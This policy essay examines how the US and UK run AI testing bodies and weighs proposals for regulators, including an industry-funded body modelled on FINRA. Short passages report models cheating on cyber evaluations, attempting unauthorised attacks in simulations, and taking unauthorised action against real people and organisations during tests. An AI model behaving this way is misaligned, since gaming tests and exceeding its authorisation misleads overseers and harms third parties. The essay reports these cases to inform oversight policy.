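Congress can make such dismissals less useful by requiring quorums and supermajorities, as the Congressional Research Service suggests. For example, a five-member AI commission with at most three members from one party might need four votes to act. The president's party could not act alone, and dismissing the other two members would leave it one vote short. But a president who wanted the commission to do nothing could dismiss them to create a deadlock. This would stop new models from being released if developers needed a licence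 first, but if developers could release anything the commission had not forbidden, the commission would be unable to block new models.

The ruling does not address required qualifications for leaders. A 2006 law requires the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to have experience managing emergencies, so a president who dismisses one expert has to nominate another. This makes it harder to give the job to an unqualified ally, but an expert can still do what the president wants. Such rules may also face a legal challenge. When President George W. Bush signed the law, he objected that it limited his choice of nominees.

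### Money, staff and inspectors general

Separate funding protects an agency from outsiders who want to cut its budget, but not from a leader who declines the money. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its funds from the Federal Reserve, and since 2020 the president has been able to dismiss its director at will. In February 2025 its acting director, Russell Vought, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau would request no money for the next quarter. A law for an AI regulator could reduce this risk by fixing the amount the agency receives and requiring it to spend a set share on testing models.

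Career staff still have civil-service protection, but it covers fewer people than before and the courts may weaken it. Gorsuch noted that a 2026 regulation opened tens of thousands more positions to an exception for jobs that involve policy. A broad reading of that exception might cover engineers who evaluate models, so Congress should state in the law that technical evaluators do not make policy.

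Inspectors general audit an agency from within and report to Congress as well as to the agency's head. They uncovered much of what the public knows about the certification of the 737 MAX. They can still expose interference, but they are not well protected from it. The law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before dismissing one, but in January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 without doing so. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

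### Duties that courts can enforce

Precise criteria in the law are probably the best substitute for removal protection. Congress could forbid the agency to license a model until the developer had passed certain tests, much as Parliament forbade keeping embryos in the laboratory beyond 14 days. A new agency head would have to follow that rule until Congress changed the law, and a court could cancel a licence that broke it. But tests for AI go out of date quickly. Congress could let the agency update them, but the president could then press the agency's head to make them easier.

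Courts can do much less when a regulator chooses not to act. Roberts repeated the established principle that the executive branch decides how aggressively to pursue violators. A president could therefore tell an AI regulator to drop an investigation, and a judge would rarely order the agency to resume it. Courts can more easily enforce a legal deadline for a particular decision, because a judge can see that the agency has missed it without setting the agency's priorities.

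Duties to publish also survive the ruling. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies, such as inviting comments on draft rules. Congress could require the regulator to publish its test results, its staff's recommendations and any changes the White House requested. A president could still overrule the staff, but publication would make it harder to claim that they had agreed. A statutory exemption from White House review would achieve less, because the president could dismiss an agency head who ignored the reviewers.

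### Enforcement outside the federal government

State officials do not work for the president, so the ruling does not affect their independence. Most states already license many uses of radioactive material under agreements with the NRC, and several federal consumer laws let state attorneys general sue. A state could fine an AI developer even after the federal regulator had decided not to act. But Congress can preempt state laws, and many states could not afford the engineers and computing power needed to test a frontier model.

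Congress can also let private individuals sue, but they generally have to show that a company has harmed them or is about to. Lawsuits therefore work better for routine risks than for catastrophic ones. A customer who lost money to a deceptive AI system can point to the loss, but someone worried about a small yearly chance of disaster would struggle to convince a judge that the harm is imminent.

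Some people use the ruling to argue for a private AI standards body, since the president would not appoint or dismiss its staff. The president could still influence such a body through any federal agency that supervised it.

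## Government AI testing centres in the United States and Britain

The US and British governments each run a centre that tests frontier AI models but cannot give companies orders. The centres' staff carry out evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. They share the results with the developer and other parts of government, and sometimes publish them. They can usually test a model before its release only if the developer agrees.

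Both governments announced their centres in November 2023, around the time of an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that developers' own safety research had no common standard, and that only governments could test for dangers to national security, because such tests draw on very sensitive knowledge. For example, to judge whether a model's answers would help someone make a chemical weapon, an examiner has to know which steps are hard, and governments keep that secret.

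Neither centre has a founding law, so either government could rename its centre, redirect it or close it without asking legislators. British ministers placed their institute in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, where it grew out of a taskforce with £100 million of public money. The US AI Safety Institute became part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory.

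Access to models depended on voluntary agreements. The US institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. By the end of 2025 the British institute, UK AISI, had a research partnership with Google DeepMind and promises of cooperation from Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release, and published the results.

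The US centre is much smaller than the British institute. It started with a budget of $10 million, and Congress again provided up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts the US budget at about an eighth of the British one, which would make the British budget around $80 million. The British institute had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024.

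A small budget can make test results misleading. In 2026 UK AISI reported that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) can solve harder problems when testers let them use more computing power. A centre that can't afford that much computing power may underestimate how dangerous a model would be in the hands of a well-funded attacker.

### From AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The US institute's original strategy covered risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. After President Trump took office in 2025, his administration planned to rename it the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, with largely the same responsibilities, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a different name without the word "safety", the Center for AI Standards and Innovation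 (CAISI). ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Lutnick as saying of AI models, "we're not going to regulate it".

MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* presented the change as a new name for the same core mission. That was largely true of the testing, since CAISI stayed in NIST and continued to make voluntary agreements with developers. But its new mandate focused on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and no longer mentioned individual rights. It also required CAISI to assess rival countries' AI systems and search them for hidden weaknesses.

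Another new task was to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". This resembles a dual mandate, although CAISI does not regulate anyone. If its staff publish evidence that an American model is dangerous, foreign governments can use it to justify the rules the centre is supposed to resist.

The autumn 2026 renaming changed much less. Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" for all AI, and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its current mandate, on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, replaces "AI" with "SI" but otherwise closely follows the June 2025 wording. It also refers to NIST's staff in general, where the older version, as reproduced by SSTI, named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory.

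### Directors and public reports in 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to direct CAISI, but replaced him within days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Burns was still completing the hiring formalities when the department picked someone else. His replacement, Chris Fall, had been an Energy Department official in Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after three months, as the Commerce Department confirmed to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* reported that Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, would become acting director. In early November the centre still had no permanent director.

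The centre also lost much of its freedom to publish. On 2 June 2026 Trump ordered the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. A week later, The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, responded in his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) to reports that the centre had orders to stop publishing its findings. He asked the White House to let the centre publish as much as possible, partly because its public comparisons of Chinese and American models helped companies avoid unsafe products.

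The centre continued publishing at first. On 17 July CAISI (2026) released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It rated the model about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier, and found that the model's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks. Later that month the centre and the British institute published a joint report on another Chinese model. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing safety reports on certain systems, and in November the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

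The centre still publishes guidance on testing methods. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), released on 24 November, NIST asks for comments on a draft about measuring uplift, which is how much a model improves what a person can do. Such guidance helps other testers, but the public cannot learn from it whether a particular model is dangerous.

There is good reason to keep some results secret, since a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help criminals repeat the attack. A centre could withhold those details and still publish its overall conclusion, as in the July reports. Most of the reports CAISI published under that name were about Chinese models, many of them open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. CAISI can test such a model after its release without anyone's consent, and an unfavourable result does not embarrass an American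 company.

### Reporting to a White House office

On 8 November 2026 the Associated Press reported that officials at CAISSI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former officials who did not want to be named. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

Critics fear that political staff could alter or tone down findings that displease the technology industry. The administration has a stake in those findings because in September it asked leading companies to police themselves under a voluntary accord. A finding that one of their new models was unsafe would suggest that self-policing was failing.

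Supporters say closeness to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Access may matter more to CAISSI than to a regulator, because CAISSI cannot give orders and must persuade people who can. After FEMA lost its direct access to the president, for example, the department that absorbed it blocked several of its budget requests. But Congress decides CAISSI's budget, so the president can only ask for more money.

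The move probably took away less legal independence than critics imply, because the centre had little to begin with. The commerce secretary could already replace its director, and the restrictions on publishing came months before staff were reportedly asked to report to the White House. The greater problem is that the new arrangement is informal, so if a White House official asks for a change to a report, there may be no record of who asked or why. A formal reporting line and a duty to publish the staff's original conclusions would give the centre the same access and make interference easier to detect.

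### Britain's change from safety to security

The British institute originally planned to study risks ranging from bias and misinformation to the loss of human control over AI. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A ministerial statement to Parliament described closer work with defence scientists and the national security community, and a new team to study criminal misuse of AI with the Home Office.

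The change let the institute concentrate on questions that few others can answer. Universities can test a released chatbot for racial bias, but they rarely have the secret knowledge needed to test whether it could help someone make chemical weapons. The narrower remit also avoids some of the competition between goals that Biber described, since complaints about biased answers could otherwise take up much of the staff's time.

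The British government's best-equipped testers no longer look for bias, even though they may see models before anyone else. Britain's equality and data protection regulators can act when an employer uses a biased system, but they usually see the finished product, when many companies may already have built services on the same model. They would have to find the problem again in each service.

Since the renaming, the institute has still published work on some everyday harms, including AI-assisted fraud, images of child sexual abuse, whether chatbots mislead voters, and sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Some everyday faults also provide evidence about larger dangers. In July 2026 the institute reported that it had found models cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capability. Cheating makes dangerous skills harder to measure, and a model that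 cheats on a test may also break rules that its users care about. Bias is less likely to provide such evidence, so dropping the work on it probably did little harm to the work on catastrophes, but that does not help people whom a biased system treats unfairly.

No British law gives the institute powers. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary after the election, had said that a Labour government would legally require companies to share test data, according to Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the institute would get binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd replied for the government that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel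 Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

The UK government's legislative programme of May 2026 contained no AI bill (Jones, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, 2026). It did include a bill to let businesses test innovative AI products under temporarily relaxed rules (Osborne Clarke, *Regulatory Outlook*, 2026).

### The evaluation of Kimi K3

A joint British and American test in July 2026 shows what such a centre can do without powers. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to let anyone download it by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) examined how well the model could carry out cyberattacks.

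In one test, the evaluators gave Kimi K3 access to a simulated company network and told it to carry out a 32-step attack. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that it completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The network was deliberately vulnerable, and nobody was defending it. The result shows that Kimi K3 can carry out such an attack, but ten attempts are too few to estimate its success rate precisely. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

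In another set of tests, models tried to exploit software flaws. Kimi K3 did not achieve a full exploit in any of the 41 tasks, while leading US models did so in 20, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The evaluators concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended companies once it had access to their networks.

Network defenders could use this warning to prepare, but neither centre could delay the model's release or require Moonshot to add safeguards. Moonshot later released the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. A British or American regulator would also have struggled to stop a company in Beijing from releasing them.

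The British institute has also published unfavourable results about companies that cooperate with it. In September 2026 it reported that in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks through other people's software more often than OpenAI's earlier models. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said in Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) that the institute's tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos in April had attracted interest from other governments.

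Testing can cause harm too. In August the institute disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations during its cyber tests, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). The institute changed its procedures and in October published an analysis of why one of the models had behaved that way. The disclosure is a good sign, but the institute was investigating its own mistake. US aviation avoids this problem by keeping its accident investigators separate from its regulator.

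### The House bill to put the US centre into law

On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish the US centre in law. The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would keep the centre in NIST and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The centre could run both classified and unclassified evaluations, whereas its present mandate covers unclassified ones. Companies would still take part voluntarily, and the centre would have no power to make or enforce rules.

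The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, twice the present amount, although Congress would still have to provide the money each year. Obernolte called this insufficient and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He withdrew the amendment after admitting that nobody yet knew the right figure, and the committee's chairman promised to work on it. The bill would also let the commerce secretary hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal pay rules, which could help the centre compete with AI companies for staff. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to remove the 15-person limit.

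The bill would also allow, but not require, the commerce secretary to study whether to move the centre to another agency in the department or make it a separate agency there. The study would recommend any changes to the centre's powers and budget, and would go to the House and Senate committees within 30 days of completion.

As a separate agency, the centre might answer directly to the commerce secretary instead of the head of NIST, but it might lose some of its daily contact with NIST's measurement scientists. Leaving NIST would not separate testing from promotion, because the centre would still be part of the Commerce Department, whose main job is to help American business. Another proposal would give a Commerce Department office powers to enforce rules on AI developers.

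The bill would give the director a right to take part in any White House process on AI policy and to send assessments directly to the National Security Council. This would put on a legal basis much of the access that supporters hope to get from the informal arrangement. The bill would not give the director a fixed term or protection from removal. The Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* left some room for Congress to protect officials who only gather information on its behalf, but this centre would mainly serve the executive branch.

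The provisions on publication are weaker. The director could publish an evaluation but would not have to, so a future administration could stop the reports again by appointing a director willing to withhold them. The first draft, the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would at least have required the centre to publish its standards and guidelines. The committee's version dropped that duty and added a requirement to follow NIST's normal publication review where practicable. The law would expire after five years, and the centre would then need a new vote to keep its legal basis.

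### Candour and consent

The main argument for a testing body without regulatory powers is that companies will tell it more. A developer that discovers an alarming ability in an unreleased model can ask government experts for help without giving evidence to an agency that might fine it. The House bill would reinforce this by forbidding any US government body, federal or local, from regulating a company's related activities using information the company had given the centre. The centre could not publish that information without the company's consent.

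Aviation provides some support for this argument. Boeing described the MCAS software in a way that would avoid extra certification work, and it would have had less reason to do so with an adviser that could not demand that work. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots, instead of the FAA. But one reason pilots report is that the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations they report promptly, which is an incentive only because the FAA can impose penalties.

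The bill's promise of confidentiality could also delay action against a dangerous model. Suppose a developer told the centre that its model had given a tester useful instructions for making a dangerous virus. The centre could advise the developer to delay release, but if the developer refused, a regulator could not use that information against it and would have to discover the danger independently, perhaps after the model was public.

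The main objection to voluntary access is that a company can reduce it whenever testing becomes inconvenient. Companies with the most worrying models also have the strongest reason to refuse it. A company can reduce access without cancelling its agreement by delivering the model a few days before launch or limiting what testers may examine. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers say they are getting far less time with models before release. Their accounts are not specifically about the two government centres, but they show how access can shrink without an open refusal.

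The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that claims about AI safety still depend entirely on evaluations by the companies or by testers they choose. The British institute's work is a partial exception, though it normally needs a company's permission to see an unreleased model. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept working with the institute despite its unfavourable reports, perhaps because they value its expertise and want good relations with governments. Those incentives might not be enough to keep a company cooperating if a finding threatened an important product launch.

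Kyle's proposal for Britain would have addressed the problem of consent without turning the institute into a regulator. A law could require developers to provide models and test data a fixed time before release, while a different agency decided whether to act on the results. Companies might still volunteer less than they would to a purely advisory body, and the law would need penalties for those that withheld a model. But the testers could publish unwelcome results without worrying about losing access to the next model.

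## The proposal for an industry-funded AI standards body

The US testing centre has little money and can examine an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body with far more money and, eventually, a right to see every frontier model before release. AI companies would pay for most of it, and the federal government would supervise it. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA is a self-regulatory organization, a private body that writes and enforces rules for the industry that funds it, under a government agency's supervision.

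### How FINRA works

Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join FINRA, so a firm that FINRA expels generally has to close. FINRA oversees more than 3,200 firms and 630,000 people who work for them. Members pay more than $1 billion a year in fees, which are based on their revenue, staff numbers and trading. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) reports that FINRA's board has 10 governors from the industry and 12 public governors, who cannot have significant business ties to a member firm.

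FINRA's staff draft its rules and its board approves them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates financial markets, then invites comments and decides whether each rule may take effect. Approved rules bind members with the force of law. The SEC can also delete FINRA's rules or add new ones. According to the Cato Institute, Congress widened the SEC's powers over such bodies in 1975, after gaps had emerged in how they policed their members.

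FINRA's examiners visit each firm at least once every four years, and riskier firms more often. If they find a violation and the firm will not settle, a panel of usually one FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry decides the case. The panel can fine a firm or bar a broker for life. The loser can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

Congress has used arrangements similar to the proposed body for futures trading, power grid reliability and horse racing. According to an article in Lawfare, AI companies already have a joint safety group, the Frontier Model Forum, which every major developer except xAI had joined. Membership is voluntary, no agency supervises the group, and no law gives it authority.

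### The restrictions of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary pre-release review of powerful models, PPC Land reported. Later that month, officials went much further in two cases. The Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's best models, and Anthropic temporarily disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI then made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal, reports that both companies called the government's moves excessive for the safety problems officials had identified.

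The government lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations, so other developers could not learn from these cases what requirements their own models would have to meet. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that officials privately admitted they could not leave AI entirely alone. It also reported that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind roughly agreed that outsiders should test frontier models before release under one national system. The companies had an obvious interest in this system, which would replace sudden orders from officials and differing state laws with a review they could plan for and help design.

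### Hassabis's plan

Hassabis proposes in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July, that the new body decide which models count as frontier models. It would set thresholds on benchmarks (standard tests of capability) and update them as models improve. The framework would cover any developer whose model passed the thresholds, including foreign companies and those that let anyone download their models. Start-ups and universities with weaker models would be exempt.

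At first, frontier developers would voluntarily give the standards body each model up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it deceived people or tried to get around its safeguards. Once these tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The body would write its first tests with the companies, then develop its own and keep them secret so that developers could not train models to pass them. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among developers.

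Thirty days is a realistic period for some testing. METR, an independent evaluator, spent a month in spring 2026 with unreleased models at four companies. But "up to" 30 days is a maximum, so a company could deliver its model just before release and still comply. Hassabis also does not say who would decide that the tests were reliable enough to become compulsory, or by when. Companies that disliked the results could argue for years that the tests needed more work.

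Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX all praised the plan. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body to be operating by the end of the year.

### The Treasury's version and the stalled order

Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar proposal, for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the proposal, but the president had not yet seen it. Officials had not settled which tests the regulator would run, who would pay for it or what the SEC would do.

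The SEC has more experience than any other agency in supervising private regulators, but it lacks the expertise and security clearances to judge whether a model could help make a weapon. Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate who had proposed an AI version of FINRA in April, would instead build the supervisor from the government's testing centre. He would move the centre out of the measurement laboratory but keep it in the Commerce Department. He thinks the department's role in promoting business matters less since *Trump v. Slaughter*, because any supervisor will now follow the president's party.

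In August, The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that the administration had circulated a draft order calling for a self-regulatory organization for frontier developers, but that the effort had stalled. An executive order could not have created a body like FINRA, because only Congress can make membership compulsory and give the body's rules the force of law. Competitors that agree to delay their products also risk breaking antitrust law unless Congress exempts them.

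Thomas suggests two steps that a president could take without a new statute. The government could sponsor voluntary agreements among AI companies under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which protects participating companies from antitrust suits. It could also refuse to buy AI from companies that ignored the agreed standards. Neither step would bind a developer that was willing to give up federal contracts.

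### The White House accord

The administration chose a looser arrangement. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The vice president presented the accord as a sign that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

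A task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the SEC, oversees the accord. It adopted its charter in mid-October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, and told companies to report incidents in which their systems misbehaved. The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published the deadlines that the companies had accepted. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

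| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Make public its plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt internal minimum standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent members of its board to check that it is complying |

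Each company will therefore rely on an auditor it has hired and a committee of its own board to check whether it keeps its promises. The auditors have no deadline, and a company that breaks a promise faces no legal penalty. Each company also sets its own minimum standards, so an auditor could truthfully report that a company had met a weak one. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain from stricter requirements, but the accord does not answer her question.

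### Industry money

The most familiar objection to an industry-funded body is that it will go easy on the companies that pay for it. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) compares such a body to credit rating agencies. Companies and banks that issue bonds pay these agencies to judge how likely investors are to be repaid. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave top grades to securities built from risky mortgages. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top grade in 2006, according to the official US inquiry into the crisis. Congress tried to fix the system in 2010, but *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?* (Partnoy, 2017) argues that the reforms failed because regulators thwarted them.

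The comparison with credit rating agencies counts against the White House accord more than against Hassabis's plan. A bond issuer that expected a poor rating could go to another agency, and a company under the accord can likewise choose a lenient auditor. But a stockbroker can't replace FINRA with another regulator, and a developer would have no alternative once a single AI body became compulsory. Because there are so few AI companies, however, that body would depend heavily on each one for money. If six developers shared its cost equally, each would provide about 17% of its income, whereas no single brokerage matters much to FINRA's budget.

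Thomas would avoid this by charging the companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. He thinks the body would have to pay AI engineers roughly $1 million a year each, so a hundred engineers would cost ten times the government testing centre's whole budget. Nguyen and colleagues would instead have AI companies fund shared testing equipment but not the people who define what "safe" means, and public-interest institutions would carry out the evaluations. Nguyen and colleagues do not say who would provide the funding that must be independent of AI companies.

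The Federation of American Scientists proposes that a federal clearinghouse accredit auditors, collect fees from developers and assign an auditor to each audit, so that developers would still pay for audits but no longer choose who conducts them. In 2010 Congress told the SEC to study a similar system for assigning credit rating agencies. The SEC did so but never introduced the system, which suggests that such a system is hard to establish once an industry is used to choosing its own examiners.

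Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, accepts that a self-regulatory organization could be part of AI regulation, but he draws on financial history to warn against a system that benefits a few established companies at the public's expense (Steele, 2026, *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader …*). He concludes that self-regulation can be only a small part of a wider set of public rules, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *The Art of Evading Regulation* (2026).

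The record of FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, supports him. The association owned the Nasdaq stock market and policed the dealers who traded on it. In 1994 two economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, studied 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares. Prices then moved in eighths of a dollar, but dealers almost never quoted an odd eighth for 70 of the shares. This cost investors money by keeping the gap between the dealers' buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. In 1996 the SEC found that the association had failed to police the dealers. The association moved its regulatory work into a separate subsidiary and gave people from outside the industry at least half the seats on its board.

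The public majority that Thomas recommends for an AI body's board is thus a reform that followed a failure. It offers only partial protection, because public governors can develop conflicts of interest. Detecting the Nasdaq failure also depended on outsiders who could see the prices. Outside researchers cannot examine an unreleased AI model in the same way, so a lenient AI body might escape notice for longer. Government supervision can also fail. Between 1992 and 2008, the SEC received six substantial complaints about Bernard Madoff's investment business but did not uncover his fraud.

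### Access, secrecy and uncertain tests

An evaluator needs access to models as well as secure funding. Nguyen and colleagues would put both in the same multi-year agreement, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. The agreement would include models that a company uses only internally. Hassabis's plan does not clearly cover these, because its review takes place before release. Under that plan, a developer could use a dangerous model in its own research for months without it being tested.

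The body's findings would also be far more sensitive than FINRA's, which may show that a firm has cheated its customers, because an AI examiner may discover a new way to attack a power grid. The body would see unreleased models from every leading company, so it would become a prime target for spies. Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and his colleagues propose three levels of disclosure from the first day. The public would see a rating, the developer would receive confidential findings, and only people with security clearances would see the details of dangerous capabilities. They worry that without such a plan, intelligence agencies would gradually classify more of the work. The government testing centre halted publication in 2026, which shows how easily the public can lose access to results.

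Nguyen and colleagues doubt that the public will trust a body that measures only what companies and security agencies fear and ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. They also expect allied governments to hesitate before accepting safety certificates from an American body that American companies pay for. They propose reserving seats for allies and public-interest groups and protecting a separate budget for assessing effects on people's rights. A separate budget would help because managers could not move the money to more urgent work. But a body with several aims would need the same few experts for each, and its work on catastrophic risk might suffer.

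AI tests are immature. A FINRA examiner can usually determine whether a broker has kept customers' money separate, but AI benchmarks become useless when every model scores near the top, testers often fail to report how uncertain their results are, and a developer may change a model after it has passed. Nguyen and colleagues therefore want the body to certify a company's procedures and continuous monitoring, not one version of a model on one day. This is sensible, but a dangerous product can still pass a sound procedure, as the 737 MAX did when Boeing and the FAA believed they had followed the rules.

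### How much power a private regulator may have

Critics of FINRA object that private bodies with public powers answer to nobody. *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (Washington Examiner, 2026) cites an earlier Examiner article that called such bodies an "administrative state inside the administrative state". The Cato Institute (2026) points out that these bodies can investigate firms, fine them and exclude them from the market, which justified some increase in federal control over the bodies.

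The courts also require such control. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not give a private body the power to regulate others unless a government agency supervises it closely. In November 2022 a federal appeals court struck down a law that let a private authority write safety rules for horse racing, because the Federal Trade Commission could approve or reject the rules but not change them. The next month, Congress gave the commission the power to change them. In November 2024 another appeals court barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

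An AI body that could keep a model off the US market would probably face the same challenge, since a ban on a company's main product can harm it as much as expulsion. Drafters could reduce the risk by letting a developer demand a government review before the ban took effect. The review would need a short deadline, and the developer would have to withhold the model in the meantime, since it could otherwise cause harm before the government reached a decision.

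These limits conflict with the main reason for preferring a private body. Thomas hopes to protect AI regulation from sudden political changes by letting only the board dismiss its members. But the courts require an agency to supervise the board, and the president can dismiss that agency's leaders. When the agency changed a rule, Thomas would require it to give reasons, invite public comments and stay within listed subjects. Courts could settle disputes. The president would have to exert pressure in public, an advantage over an ordinary agency, but a smaller one than Thomas's description of the board suggests.

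Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, is similarly cautious in an abstract reprinted on Legal Theory Blog (*Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny*, 2026). He finds a serious case for relying on private experts, because the government lacks knowledge and moves slowly, but warns that supporters may underestimate the constitutional barriers and the failures of earlier bodies.

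### A private standard-setter on the accounting model

In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, proposes a much smaller role for the government. He argues that any federal AI regulator would now answer to the White House. Leading developers already publish safety frameworks and test reports, so he thinks they mainly lack a common written standard and independent auditors to check that they follow it. He points to accounting, where private experts wrote the rules and became more independent of the industry in three steps.

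In 1973 accountants' professional bodies set up and ran the International Accounting Standards Committee in London. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) refused to recognise the committee's rules unless it changed. In 2001 a new board replaced the committee. Its full-time members gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew salaries from a foundation that they did not control. In 2009 a group of public authorities, including the SEC and the European Commission, gained a veto over appointments but no power over the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the board's standards. The United States uses standards from a similar private board of its own.

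This history shows that private experts can write rules that governments accept, but also how much those experts needed governments. The club reformed because the SEC refused to recognise its work, and companies follow the standards because the law or a stock exchange requires it. The three steps took 36 years. Politicians also put pressure on the boards without controlling appointments. In October 2008, after the European Commission threatened to change the rules itself, the international board hurriedly let banks avoid reporting some of their losses. The American board relaxed its own rules in April 2009, three weeks after members of Congress had berated its chairman at a hearing.

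Good standards did not ensure honest auditors either. Arthur Andersen approved accounts that concealed huge debts at the energy company Enron, which paid it $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work in 2000. In 2002, after Enron collapsed, Congress created a board, supervised by the SEC, to inspect the auditors of public companies. An AI standard-setter would need a similar body, which would bring back much of the government control that Gadinis hopes to avoid.

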